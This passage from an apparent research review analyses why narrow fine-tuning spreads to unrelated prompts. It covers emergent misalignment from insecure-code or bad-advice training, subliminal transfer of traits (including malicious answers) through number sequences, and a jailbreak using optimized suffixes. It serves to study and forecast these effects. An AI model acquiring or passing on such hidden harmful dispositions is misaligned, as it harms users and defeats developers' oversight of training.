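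When the graph includes anchors, the label propagation solution has the same form, a row of kernel values times an inverse table times the labels, but its kernel is the inverse of the matrix that holds the graph's links and anchors. Both methods smooth the trained changes over other inputs, but differ in which inputs count as similar. The graph kernel is never negative, and with labels of 0 and 1 its forecasts stay between 0 and 1. With the tangent kernel, the forecast for an untrained output can be a change in the opposite direction from the trained one, or a larger change.

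A linear model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the only training example requires the output at (1, 0) to rise by 1. Gradient descent raises the first weight by 1 and leaves the second alone, with these results:

| Untrained input | Distance from (1, 0) | Cosine similarity to (1, 0) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
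| (3, 4) | 4.47 | 0.60 | 3 |

The output at (3, 4) moves six times as much as the output at (0.5, 0.5), although (3, 4) is much further from the training input. Cosine similarity also ranks these two inputs wrongly, because it does not depend on gradient length and the gradient at (3, 4) is much longer.

Adding an example that holds the output at (0.5, 0.5) fixed forces the weights to change by (1, −1), so the output at (3, 4) falls by 1 instead of rising by 3. Mixing ordinary chat into a fine-tuning set might likewise preserve the model's behavior on some prompts but push it in a new direction on others.

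### A lower limit on spread

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues used this geometry to prove that some fine-tuning has to spread. Their theorem applies to a model trained by gradient descent on squared error. They measure spread as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on an *evaluation population*, which can be any group of inputs whose outputs were not meant to change.

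The *fine-tuning tangent space* is the set of all weight changes that are sums of multiples of the training gradients. For a direction *v* of length 1 in this space, let s(v) be the average squared change in the evaluation population's outputs per unit of movement along *v*, calculated from the starting model's gradients. The tangent-space overlap γ is the square root of the smallest s(v). It is large only if every direction in the tangent space affects the population's outputs.

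If the required changes are small enough and the gradients vary slowly as the weights move, the theorem states that

spread ≥ C (γ ‖r‖ / σ_max)².

*C* is a universal constant, ‖r‖ is the norm of the vector of required changes, and σ_max is the most that a unit of weight movement can change the vector of training outputs. If σ_max is large, a small movement is enough to fit the examples, so the theorem guarantees less spread.

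The proof has three main steps. First, fitting the examples requires a change of size ‖r‖, so the weights must move at least about ‖r‖/σ_max. (The proof allows an extra factor of two because the gradients may change during training.) Second, almost all of this movement stays inside the tangent space, since each training step follows gradients close to the original ones. Third, each unit of movement inside that space changes the population's outputs by at least γ, by the definition of γ. The proof must also show that the error from treating the model as linear is too small to cancel this effect, which requires the changes to be small. Small movement, which theorists usually treat as a sign that training is well behaved, makes spread unavoidable here because it confines the update to directions that affect the population.

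In the linear example, suppose (3, 4) and (0.5, 0.5) each make up half of the evaluation population. The only available direction is (1, 0), along which the squared changes are 9 and 0.25. Their average, 4.625, is γ², and the spread is half of that, or 2.31. More careful training could not lower the spread as long as gradient descent starts from the same weights and fits this one example.

### Tests on small models

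Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model, a two-layer network, and a small model with one attention layer, which lets a language model combine information from different tokens. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of 80 numbers each. They first trained the models on 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B, then changed the labels of 8 to 100 examples from A and fine-tuned on those. They measured how far the outputs changed on 1,000 new inputs from B and averaged each result over 40 random trials.

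In the first test, inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two populations shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, measured spread in the linear model rose sixtyfold, from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all six. In the attention model it rose from 0.006 to 0.149. Distance between the populations cannot explain these increases, because both populations are centered on zero and the average squared distance between their inputs is therefore the same however many directions they share.

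The second test kept the centers of A and B together and increased the variance of B to dozens of times that of A. Inputs from B then lay further from the training examples on average, yet spread increased. The researchers conclude that distance in input space does not predict spread. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because stretching an input in a linear model makes its output more sensitive to any change in the weights. The result also applies only to plain distance between inputs. Cosine similarity ignores stretching, and studies of language models compare activations rather than inputs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, for instance, found that closeness in activation space predicted which prompts would get harmful answers.

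The team also added a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. In the attention model, trained on 100 examples, the penalty greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spread remained large where overlap was large. The linear example suggests why. A penalty that halves the weight change there cuts the change at (3, 4) from 3 to 1.5, but it also halves the trained change, so the ratio between them stays the same. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* describes a similar pattern, in which many methods for stabilizing training slowed the loss of broad abilities without changing how much ability a model lost for a given gain on the task.

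### How far the theorem reaches

None of these experiments used a language model, and Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the explanation for real fine-tuning will take more detailed study. The theorem also assumes squared error, whereas the loss used to train language models falls as the probability of each correct token rises. That loss never quite reaches zero, so training can keep pushing the outputs further apart, and the formula has no fixed list of required changes to use.

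A more serious limitation is that the bound weakens as examples are added, because γ depends on the least sensitive direction in the tangent space. Suppose the linear example gains a second training input, (0, 1), whose output must stay the same. The weights still change by (1, 0), and the spread is still 2.31. But the tangent space now covers the whole plane, including a direction that hardly affects either evaluation input, so γ² falls from 4.625 to 0.005 and the bound drops more than 900-fold.

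Real datasets are far larger than those in the experiments. The insecure-code set has 6,000 examples, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,100 generated training prompts for each of the narrow datasets in its study of misalignment. Every token of every answer adds outputs to fit. For any given population, at least one of the many directions in the tangent space probably has little effect, in which case the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

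This analysis doesn't apply when there are fewer trainable weights than outputs, because it requires the training gradients to be independent of one another. A rank-1 adapter on a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 10,240 trainable weights, while 6,000 answers of just two tokens each have more than 12,000 outputs. Yet training a single rank-1 adapter on bad advice caused emergent misalignment.

A small γ does not mean that a fine-tune is safe, as the second training input shows. A large γ means that the outputs must change, but it does not determine whether the answers become crueler or just longer. A developer who can compute gradients would learn more from the kernel regression formula, which gives the size and direction of the change in each output. The formula is accurate only if the gradients stay nearly constant.

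### Is real fine-tuning close to linear?

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured how far fine-tuned models departed from their linear approximations. They trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, and varied the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They proved that a strong enough penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to its linear approximation.

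The penalty helped somewhat. On a set of movie-review sentences, the predictions of the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation diverged by 0.54 without a penalty, 0.43 with a fairly strong one, and 0.32 with the strongest. Accuracy was 91.6%, 91.2% and 89.3%, respectively. Weaker penalties slightly increased the divergence. Developers may therefore have to impose near-linearity, and most of the fine-tunes known to spread had no such penalty. The comparison used only data from the trained task, so it doesn't show how good the approximation is on unrelated prompts.

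Kernel calculations can take far less time than fine-tuning. To predict how well a model would learn a task on one set of restaurant and business reviews, Rahimi Afzal's team computed the kernel on 32 examples. This took about four minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for fine-tuning.

Results for larger models are more favorable. Wang and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel (NTK) while training adapters on Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B to judge the sentiment of financial text. The kernel's overall size changed, but the cosine similarity between its current and original values stayed above 0.99, which they call "NTK-like behavior". They also used the starting kernel to choose 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from a specialist field. Training on this mix raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialist examples alone. The starting model's gradients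 evidently help predict which data will be useful for a known task.

A similarity of 0.99 is less reassuring for side effects. At that similarity, Wang's theorem allows an error at each step of up to about 14% of the largest change the starting kernel could make to the outputs. On prompts that training affects only weakly, such an error could be larger than the effect. The measure also gives most weight to the largest kernel values, so the fine differences between prompts could change a lot without lowering the similarity much.

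In a linear model with one training example, side effects grow in proportion to the fit, so a model that had learned nearly all of the task would show nearly all of the spread. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, however, misalignment came late, and even in the harder cases, stopping at 75 to 87% of task progress left the models aligned.

When a linear model is trained on many examples, gradient descent first fits the patterns that most of the training gradients share. Spread could appear late because it comes from patterns fitted later. The outputs may also drift steadily while the rate of misaligned answers appears to jump. A kernel forecasts changes in a model's raw outputs, which determine the log-odds of an answer. If the log-odds of a harmful answer rise from −10 to −6 and then to −2, its probability goes from 0.005% to 0.25% to 12%, and a typical test would detect only the last step.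 The late onset therefore does not rule out near-linear training, but a forecaster would have to predict the log-odds quite accurately to get the rates right.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

If the gradient account is correct, training on insecure code should push a model toward harmful answers more than training on secure code does, and this difference should be predictable from the gradients. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues came close to testing that prediction in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples from the original experiment and scored each by the average similarity between its gradient and those of harmful answers that the fine-tuned models had given to questions unrelated to code. To save computation, they compressed the gradients and used only the last four blocks of layers.

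The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no information.

| Model used for the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | After insecure-code training | Before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24 billion weights) | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen (32 billion weights) | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
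| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

In Mistral, the gradients of insecure code and harmful answers are strongly linked (0.865), but only once the model is already misaligned. A forecast has to use the last column, where every value is close to chance. In the original Mistral model, the gradients of secure code aligned slightly more with those of the harmful answers than the gradients of insecure code did. Even these figures were calculated with answers that nobody would have before training.

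Mistral's jump from 0.431 to 0.865 seems to conflict with the stable kernels that Wang's team observed. This may be partly because the two groups measured different things. Reddy's scores use gradients of the loss, which combine the gradients of the outputs with the model's current errors, and training on insecure code changes those errors even if the kernel stays the same. Insecure-code training may also change the kernel more than training on financial text does. Nobody appears to have tracked the kernel during a fine-tune that caused emergent misalignment.

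The failure in the starting models is stronger evidence against simple gradient similarity than against the full kernel regression. Average similarity ignores interactions between training examples, which were enough to reverse the change at (3, 4) in the linear example. It may also pick up features such as answer length or format, and earlier layers might have carried a signal that the last four blocks did not. *TAME* (2026) argues that scoring whole examples is too coarse, because the loss is computed on individual tokens and only some of them may carry the signal for misalignment.

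Gradients computed before fine-tuning worked better when the harm was closer to the training data. Reddy's group used an untuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a general collection of requests and answers, by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe answers. Removing the top-scoring 20% before training made three other small models harder to attack. An attack that appends an optimized string of characters to harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 47.7% after training on the full collection and 47.3% when a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples.

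In this case, gradients computed before training identified harmful influence that a reader missed. It does not test narrow fine-tuning, because Tulu 3 covers many tasks. The forecasters also knew which kind of harm to look for, and complying with a harmful request is much closer to following ordinary instructions than praising Nazis is to writing insecure code.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

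In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, the spread of a trait through data whose meaning is unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model with a trait such as a preference for owls generates thousands of number sequences. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names owls far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

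Cloud's group used gradients to explain why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of the outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. One training step toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. So the student moves in the same general direction as the teacher did, or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If the teacher acquired the trait through a small step of gradient descent, the student's first step cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task, apart from errors that vanish as the steps shrink.

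In the linear model, suppose the teacher learned to raise its output at (1, 0) by 1, so its weights changed by (1, 0). A student trained only on the teacher's output at (1, 1) changes its own weights by (0.5, 0.5), which raises its output at (1, 0) by 0.5. If it is also trained on the teacher's output at (1, −1), it recovers the teacher's full weight change. Training only on the output at (0, 1) leaves the student's weights unchanged, because the teacher's output there never changed.

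If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to Δ, and its gradients differ too. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this with small networks. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, then used random noise as input to train students to match extra outputs that the teacher's training had not used. Students with the teacher's starting weights recognized 75% of digits without seeing a labeled one. Those with different starting weights recognized 9.5%, which is about chance.

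The team also found a large effect in a language model. After training on number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, Qwen2.5-7B named the cat as its favorite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% after training on sequences from an ordinary teacher. The rate was 34% when the training data was instead the teacher's answers to medical questions. The researchers suggest that random numbers cover more of a model's gradient directions than text on one subject does. They did not measure the kernel in the language model, so this is a conjecture.

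In the formula ηJᵀJΔ, Δ comes from the teacher and *J* comes from the training data. Askin and colleagues found a similar split in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Changing the data while keeping the teacher fixed affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

Shared starting weights do not guarantee a large effect. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that transfer between small networks weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the shared start. In another test, they trained a teacher to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained students to copy only its outputs on handwritten digits. A narrow network picked up about 41% of the confusion, and convolutional networks picked up almost none. They also calculated from the gradients how much of the teacher's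 hidden change was visible in its digit outputs. The result was 11% for the narrow network and about zero for the convolutional ones, so the calculation ranked them correctly. But it requires knowing the hidden change, so a developer who does not suspect one cannot use it.

A few tokens can also hold most of the signal in the data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was under a biased prompt and under neutral ones. On average, five tokens per sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference when the bias was a preference for owls, and 71% when it was toward malicious answers.

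*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results that are hardest to explain with the gradient argument. In its experiments with open models, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks, weakened at higher ones, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Cloud's argument applies to any set of trainable weights, so by itself it doesn't explain why the effect disappears when all of them can change. It guarantees only that the first step does not point away from the trait, so the effect could be too small to measure. With more weights available, the student may be able to reproduce the numbers in ways that barely affect its preferences.

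The effect also depended on the text around the question. After rank-32 training with Qwen's standard opening instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction preceded the question, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A gradient forecast would therefore have to use the same adapter as the planned training, and users' prompts with all the text that will surround them. A kernel computed over all the weights on the bare questions could predict spread that never occurs.

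## Distance between prompts in the model's activations

Computing gradients for every prompt takes a lot of compute, and no one has yet predicted emergent misalignment from them before training. Activations require less, only one pass through the model per prompt. On a simple reading of the smoothness assumption, a trained behavior is strongest near the fine-tuning examples and fades with distance. If that is right, the distances between prompts in the starting model's activations should predict which answers will change most.

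### Harm falls with distance from the training data

Mingxuan Li, Qirun Dai, Heran Wang and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago tested this idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. To find test prompts that leave room for a harmful answer, they drew 2,000 prompts at random from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a small Qwen model answer each one under a system prompt that told it to be evil. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil), and the team kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50.

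The team then fine-tuned open models with 14 to 32 billion weights in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Four models learned from insecure code and four from bad medical advice. Two learned from risky financial advice and two from encouragement to take up extreme sports. For each combination, the analysis had five steps:

1. Run the starting model on the training prompts and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at one layer.
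2. Average these activations to get the centroid of the training data.
3. Record the activation of each test prompt at the same layer and position. Its centroid distance is one minus its cosine similarity to the centroid.
4. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test prompts, and have GPT-5.4 grade the answers.
5. Sort the prompts by distance, put them into bins of up to 20, average the scores in each bin, and compute the rank correlation between distance and score.

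A rank correlation is −1 if the score falls at every step away from the centroid and 0 if the score has no tendency to rise or fall. The average over the 12 combinations was −0.73 after fine-tuning and −0.07 before. So the prompts closest to the training data generally got the most harmful answers, but only after fine-tuning.

Two other open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, also showed negative correlations. The correlation was weaker in GPT-OSS-120B after training on insecure code, perhaps because that model gave few harmful answers.

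### How strong the relation is

The headline correlation of −0.73 is across bins, and averaging over a bin removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If scores fell linearly with distance and everything else about a prompt added independent noise, a correlation of only −0.22 across single prompts would produce −0.72 across bins of 20, which is the average Pearson correlation the team found. Distance would then explain about half of the variation between bins but only 5% of the variation between prompts. Binning did not create the relation, because the untrained models' scores were binned the same way and showed almost none. But a developer should expect predictions for a single prompt to be much less accurate than −0.73 suggests.

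For each combination, the team also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, and nobody can identify that layer before training. Choosing the layer this way inflates the reported correlation but doesn't fully explain it, since correlations were negative across many layers. A real forecast would have to fix the layer in advance, perhaps based on earlier fine-tunes of the same model.

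The grades are noisy too. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the researchers' own scores on 200 answers they graded by hand, and its agreement with two other language models was about the same. Random grading errors would weaken a correlation between distance and harm. Grading errors could strengthen it only if they depended on distance, for instance if GPT-5.4 graded advice more harshly than translations.

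Open-endedness is a more serious problem. A request for a poem gives a model more freedom than a request to translate a sentence, and so more room to produce something harmful. When GPT-5.4 rated the prompts for open-endedness, the more open-ended ones lay closer to the medical, financial and sports data. So in eight of the 12 combinations, a model could have given worse answers to nearby prompts simply because those prompts were open-ended. The untrained models are a weak control for this, because a well-behaved model has no harmful tendency for an open-ended prompt to bring out.

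Open-endedness had no strong relation to distance from the insecure code dataset. Even so, the correlations for the four models trained on that dataset ranged from −0.64 to −0.86 on all 2,000 prompts, without the filter. Open-endedness therefore probably does not explain the whole effect, but the paper does not report how much of the correlation on the advice datasets would remain if open-endedness were held constant.

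A forecaster can also estimate, from a prompt's text alone, how easily it could receive a coherent but harmful answer. Askin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label 240 prompts this way as low, medium or high. After narrow fine-tuning, all three models tested generally gave more misaligned answers to prompts with higher labels. Centroid distance should predict misalignment better than labels like these before anyone relies on it.

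### Models that are harmful without fine-tuning

If some prompts simply lead to harmful answers, they should do so no matter how a model became harmful. To test this, the Chicago team made four models harmful without training them. In one version, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to act maliciously. In another, they put eight examples of evil answers before each question. The table shows the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure-code centroid on the 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

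| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Malicious system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

Only fine-tuning gave a negative correlation of consistent strength. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* concludes that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona, and that prompted models show no trend with distance. The average correlation for the system prompt is close to zero, but it combines a strong negative correlation in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma. In Olmo, the system prompt reproduced the fine-tuning result almost exactly, so the pattern in that model may have little to do with training.

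The comparison is also unfair because the team measured distance from a set of coding requests, while the in-context examples answered eight general questions, such as what to do when bored, and contained no code. If harm spread outward from the examples, it would be strongest near general questions and so probably far from code. That would produce positive correlations, which three of the four models had. A fair test would measure distance from the examples themselves.

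Other evidence suggests that prompting and training have more in common. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time and measured the side effects on the rest. The side effects of system prompts and fine-tuning for the same trait had a rank correlation of 0.58. For in-context examples, the correlation with fine-tuning was 0.67 in a model that had only been pretrained but 0.16 in its assistant version. These correlations compare which traits change, rather than which prompts they change on as the Chicago figures do, so a system prompt and a fine-tune could make a model worse in the same ways but on different questions.

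### Small changes to a prompt

The 822 prompts differ widely in meaning, so the team also tested whether distance predicts behavior at a finer scale. They took the eight selected questions from the original insecure-code study and made 200 variants by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. The fine-tuned models answered each variant 30 times. Although the added tokens were meaningless, the average harm score varied by 52 to 74 points across versions of the same question, depending on the model.

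Centroid distance barely predicted which variants would get worse answers. Its correlations with harm were −0.06, −0.10 and −0.12 for the three fine-tuned models in this test. When the team paraphrased the questions instead, the correlations were −0.23, −0.03 and 0.07.

Two prompts can be equally far from the centroid but lie on opposite sides of it, and distance cannot tell them apart. The team therefore fitted a direction. For test prompt *i*, let x_i be the starting model's activation averaged over the tokens of its answer, μ the matching average for the training data, and y_i the fine-tuned model's harm score. The fitted direction *v* minimizes

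average of [(x_i − μ) · v − y_i]² + α‖v‖²,

where the last term keeps *v* small and the team chose α by testing on held-out prompts. The predicted harm of a new prompt with activation *x* is (x − μ) · v. If *v* is (10, 0), for example, activations one unit to the right and left of the centroid get predictions of 10 and −10, although their distances are equal.

The team fitted *v* on the 822 chat prompts and applied it to variants of the eight questions. The correlations were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.75 for added tokens and 0.42, 0.33 and 0.33 for paraphrases. Activations therefore contain information about harm that distance doesn't capture. But fitting *v* requires the fine-tuned model's scores on hundreds of prompts, so this method can't forecast harm before training, though it can extend a test of an existing model to new prompts.

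Given these results, centroid distance may indicate that fine-tuning is more likely to affect answers about home repair than answers about grammar, but developers can't rely on it to predict whether fine-tuning will affect the answer to another wording of the same question.

### Prediction from activations before training

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried to explain why narrow fine-tuning affects some questions more than others. They did not use the training data in their calculation. For each test question, they projected the starting model's activation onto 150 random directions and squared the results. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the harmlessness of the answers after fine-tuning from these 150 numbers. They used the lasso, a fitting method that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero.

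The experiments used Qwen models with 32 billion weights, trained on financial advice or insecure code. On questions kept out of the fit, the predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores (R²). Their typical error was 16.4 points in the best case and 20.8 in the worst, compared with 24.1 and 24.0 for predicting the average score on every question. Activations from the pretrained model, before it became an assistant, predicted the scores about as well.

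An R² of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of 0.72 across individual questions, which is much harder to reach than the same correlation across bins of 20. But like the Chicago team's fitted direction, the method requires graded answers from the fine-tuned model. The result shows that a question's exposure can be partly predicted from the starting model, but not that anyone could have made that prediction without those grades.

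The method also can't separate the effect of a particular dataset from a question's general tendency to get bad answers. On the two larger question sets, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the pretrained model's, so some questions may be risky whatever the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation, because every dataset would then produce the same pattern of scores across questions.

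In a separate experiment, the researchers recorded how fine-tuning shifted the activations of the training prompts and of the test prompts, to test whether the two sets of shifts had directions in common. They could largely reconstruct the shift on each test prompt from the average shift on the training prompts and the 128 directions in which those training shifts varied most. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token.

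The match was closer for some test prompts than for others, and the starting model's activations helped predict which. For each test prompt, the researchers subtracted the training average from its original activation and measured how much of the difference lay in the 128 main directions of variation among the training prompts. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the shifts at layer 32 of 64, but only 26% at the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained at most 9%.

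Ranking prompts by how much their directions overlap with the training data can give a different order from ranking them by distance to the centroid. Suppose the training activations are (−5, 1), (0, 1) and (5, 1). Their centroid is (0, 1), and they vary only horizontally. A test prompt at (5, 1) is five units from the centroid, but its difference from the centroid lies entirely in the training direction. A prompt at (0, 2) is only one unit away but has no overlap. Using overlap to predict spread fits a toy experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning spread more when there were more shared directions.

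The 84% figure describes shifts in activations, and two prompts can shift in the same direction without both receiving harmful answers. The result was weaker at the last layer, just before the model produces its output, which is a reason for caution in predicting behavior from these shifts. The experiment also used only one model family, low-rank adapters and one layer at a time.

Overlap and centroid distance, like a graph of prompts, leave out the training answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, once with the most upvoted answers and once with the most downvoted. Both versions caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more, even though the questions, and therefore the centroid, were identical.

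### Shared task or shared topic

A prompt can be close to the training data in topic or in the kind of answer it asks for. Most studies of emergent misalignment vary the topic but always ask for advice, so the two are hard to separate. Askin and colleagues varied both, combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one). They trained each model on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, then tested it on all 12.

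Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and it varied less with the topic. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because answers in both tasks can tell a user directly what to do.

The training task also strongly affected the total amount of spread. Averaged over all 12 test sets, OLMo-3-7B gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on tutoring but only 24.2% after training on summarization. When the same models were grouped by training topic, the rates ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

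Prompts that share the training task don't always draw more misaligned answers than prompts that share only the topic, so one can't rank prompts by task alone. One Qwen3-14B student model learned from a teacher that researchers had trained on bad medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned answers to 45% of requests for financial tutoring, which shared the task, and to 75% of requests for medical advice, which shared the topic. Advice may leave more room for harm than tutoring does.

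The researchers checked the pattern in an artificial language, where they could control both kinds of similarity. Each prompt is a sequence of "steps" that stand for ideas. The topic determines which steps occur and which can follow which. The task is a rule for choosing the answer, and each rule has two versions, such as repeating the last step or the first. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, taught it the "aligned" version of every rule, and then trained it on the other version for one task in one topic.

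After ten training steps, the wrong version became 84 to 93 percentage points more common on that task in all five topics, including one almost unrelated to the training topic. On the other five tasks, the increase ranged from 0 to 78 points. In this model, at least, a distance that mainly reflected topic would have been a very poor predictor of the spread.

It was also not always obvious which tasks were similar. The retrained rule depended on which steps appear more than once. A rule about the most and least frequent steps changed by 59 to 78 points, but a rule about which step forms a majority, which also involves counting, hardly changed. A person reading the rules would probably not have predicted this difference, which may come from how the model computes the answers.

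Askin and colleagues did not compare these results with distances between activations, but there are signs that the activations in the other two studies reflect the task. The Chicago team found that its medical, financial and sports datasets, which differ in topic but all consist of requests for advice, lay close together and far from insecure code. Zhang and colleagues found that overlap predicted shifts at layer 32 much better when computed from the last prompt token than from the average over all tokens, which explained only 25% of the variation. The model begins its answer at the last token, so that token's activation may reflect the kind of answer more, and the topic less, than the average does.

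If so, the task is the kind of hidden factor that can connect distant points in semi-supervised learning. A request for medical advice and one for financial advice may use very different words but have the same relation to the answer.

### Detoxification across languages

An older result on wanted spread supports the same conclusion. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models on 24,576 English pairs, each made up of a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the harmless continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt.

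In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the chance that at least one of the 25 outputs was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. In Llama3-8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The use of adapters for the larger models may explain the smaller effect.

Toxicity fell more in some languages than in others, and the team could partly predict the size of the drop from mGPT's representations. Using 200 toxic prompts translated into each language, they measured how often they could match a foreign sentence to its English version by comparing representations. Languages with higher matching accuracy had larger drops in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. Spanish, German and other languages related to English did best, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech did worst.

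Those last four languages also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the correlation does not separate the effect of geometry from that of how much text the model had seen in each language. Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the model uses shared components across languages. The team used English prompts to find 36 neurons, out of the model's 196,608, that promoted toxic words. Turning these neurons down, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

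However, similarity between languages was not enough for a behavior to spread. Earlier studies found that training models to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly to other languages, even well-represented ones such as Chinese. Different models and methods may explain some of that difference. But if one behavior can spread between two languages while another can't, the relevant similarity depends on the behavior as well as the prompts.

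### Why distance can fail in one space and work in another

Awasthi and colleagues found that distance between inputs did not predict spread in toy models, while the Chicago team found that distance between activations did predict it in language models. These results are compatible because a network can map distant inputs to similar activations and nearby inputs to different ones.

A network with one input number *x* and two hidden neurons shows this. The neurons compute max(0, 3 − x) and max(0, x − 3), so the first is active when x is below 3 and the second when x is above 3. The output is a weighted sum of the two, and training changes only those two weights. Suppose we train the network on one example, x = 2.5, until its output there rises by 1. The activation there is (0.5, 0), so gradient descent raises the first weight by 2.

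| Untrained input | Distance from 2.5 | Activation | Cosine similarity of activations | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.5 | (3, 0) | 1 | 6 |

Input distance ranks 0 as the least exposed of the three inputs, but its output changes most. Cosine similarity correctly separates 3.5 from the others but ranks 0 and 2 as equal. Only the tangent kernel, which here is the dot product of the activations, gives the right order. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a similar network to make the general point that once an input crosses a neuron's threshold, its gradient can have directions that no training input's gradient had, and training cannot correct errors in those directions.

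The choice of distance measure can reverse the result even within one set of activations. In Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, cosine similarities ranged only from 0.95 to 0.99 while activation lengths varied widely, so straight-line distance from the centroid tracked length almost perfectly. Prompts with longer activations tended to get more harmful answers. As a result, harmfulness rose with straight-line distance and fell with cosine distance for the same prompts. Awasthi's group had seen much the same thing when they stretched one population of inputs.

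Activations are only one factor in the gradient; the other is the backward signal. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) compared activations for unrelated texts in Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE models and found that their cosine similarities were mostly positive. The paper infers that activation similarity mainly affects how strongly one example influences another, while the backward signal largely determines whether that influence is positive or negative.

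This may be why centroid distance predicts emergent misalignment as well as it does. All the answers in a harmful dataset push the model in roughly the same direction, so the activations determine how much its response to each prompt changes. A single distance would probably be less informative for a dataset whose examples push in different directions, such as harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat.

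### One centroid cannot test for clusters

The Chicago results support a loose version of the smoothness assumption, in which average harm declines with distance across prompts that differ in meaning. Semi-supervised theory needs a stricter version. Lang's theorem, for instance, requires most neighbors of a prompt to get the same label as the prompt. If neighbors are versions of one question with a few extra tokens, harm scores that vary by 52 to 74 points are hard to reconcile with that requirement. These variants also differed considerably in their activations, so they may not be neighbors in the model's activation space. Smoothness could then still hold, but rewording a prompt would not be a way to find its neighbors.

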